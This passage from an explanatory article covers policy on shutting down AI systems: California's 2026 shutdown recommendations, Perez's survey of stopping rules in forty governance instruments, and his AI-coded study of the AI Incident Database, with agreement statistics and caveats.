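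The order revived parts of SB 1047, a bill that Newsom had vetoed in 2024, as Kuang (2026) reports in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*. The bill would have required developers to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", which it defined to cover only the models and modified versions that the developer controlled. This definition clearly left out copies in other people's hands, which avoided the ambiguity in Lieu's draft.

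California published its recommendations on November 18. According to the governor's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), companies should develop independently verified plans for containing and shutting down their models, and the state should be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026), a reprint of a CalMatters article, says this power would apply when companies refuse to contain a system that has gone wrong.

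The plan would also cut the time for reporting critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours and require developers of large systems to demonstrate that they can shut those systems down. A regulator could ask for this demonstration on a robot with its radio switched off. But the recommendations concern frontier developers, and the published summaries don't mention machines that run a model offline.

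The recommendations are not law. From December 7, legislators could introduce bills based on them, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work quickly with legislators on "real shutdown authority".

### Seven instruments out of forty

Perez looked for stopping rules in forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contained binding requirements. None of the forty fully explained how different parties should coordinate a stop, what evidence they must preserve, and when the system may run again.

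He assessed the instruments with four questions: what can be stopped and how, who may stop it, what evidence justifies a stop, and whose knowledge counts in the decision. Korea's law on intelligent information services, for example, provides for an emergency shutdown only when a government agency requests one. No AI-specific American law authorizes anyone to halt a running system, so the Commerce Department used export rules against Anthropic in June.

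The figure of seven depends on which instruments Perez chose and what he counted as binding. He finished this version in early October, before California's recommendations. Because his survey is about AI governance, it barely covers the many older rules for machinery. Those rules may require a factory robot to have an emergency stop even if no AI law mentions one.

### Testing the claim about missing technology

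In a separate study of the AI Incident Database, Perez found that the missing element in physical harms was mostly technical. This finding supports requiring better stops on robots.

He started with 1,480 incidents from 2003 to 2026. He used 80 of them to develop his method and gave the other 1,400 to two AI systems from rival companies, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex. Each answered the same questions without seeing the other's answers:

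1. Was AI central to the harm? If not, the incident was dropped.
2. What stopped the system? The options were an automatic cutoff, a company's decision, an infrastructure provider, a court, a government order, or nothing.
3. Could something have stopped it? If no means of stopping it existed, was the missing element technical or legal?

Perez fixed the questions before the coding began. He registered a procedure for settling disagreements later, after looking at disagreements in a preview of 200 incidents, so the procedure wasn't completely independent of the data. He decided the hard cases himself.

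The two systems agreed much more often about what happened than about what could have happened:

| Question | Agreement | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Was AI central to the harm? | 91% | 0.47 |
| What stopped the system? | 80% | 0.46 |
| Could something have stopped it? | 60% | 0.32 |

Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Based on the figures for the third question, the two systems would have agreed about 41 percent of the time by chance, so their 60 percent agreement is a modest improvement. The claim about missing technology depends on this question, so it is the least certain of the main findings. Two language models may also make the same mistakes because they learned from much of the same text, and their agreement would not reveal this.

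The database contains publicly reported harms and near misses, so a robot that someone stops in time often doesn't appear in it. This makes stops look rarer than they are. Incidents involving agentic systems, the group that includes self-driving cars and patrolling robots, were also rare, so conclusions about them rest on fewer cases. Perez found that stops became more common as systems became more autonomous. This could mean that autonomous systems are easier to stop, that people watch them more closely, or that their accidents attract more attention.

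Even with these limits, the finding fits the Reaper, the Fire Scout and the Shadow. Their operators had full authority to stop them but no working way to do it, so a new legal power would not have helped.

Perez proposes a duty to maintain a means of stopping an AI agent at every place where someone could halt it, along with backups for when a stop fails. This duty has a precedent in an American law from 1893, which required railways to fit trains with brakes that the driver could control from the engine. The driver already had the authority to stop the train, so Congress did not need to grant it. The law made railways install the equipment before the train left the station.
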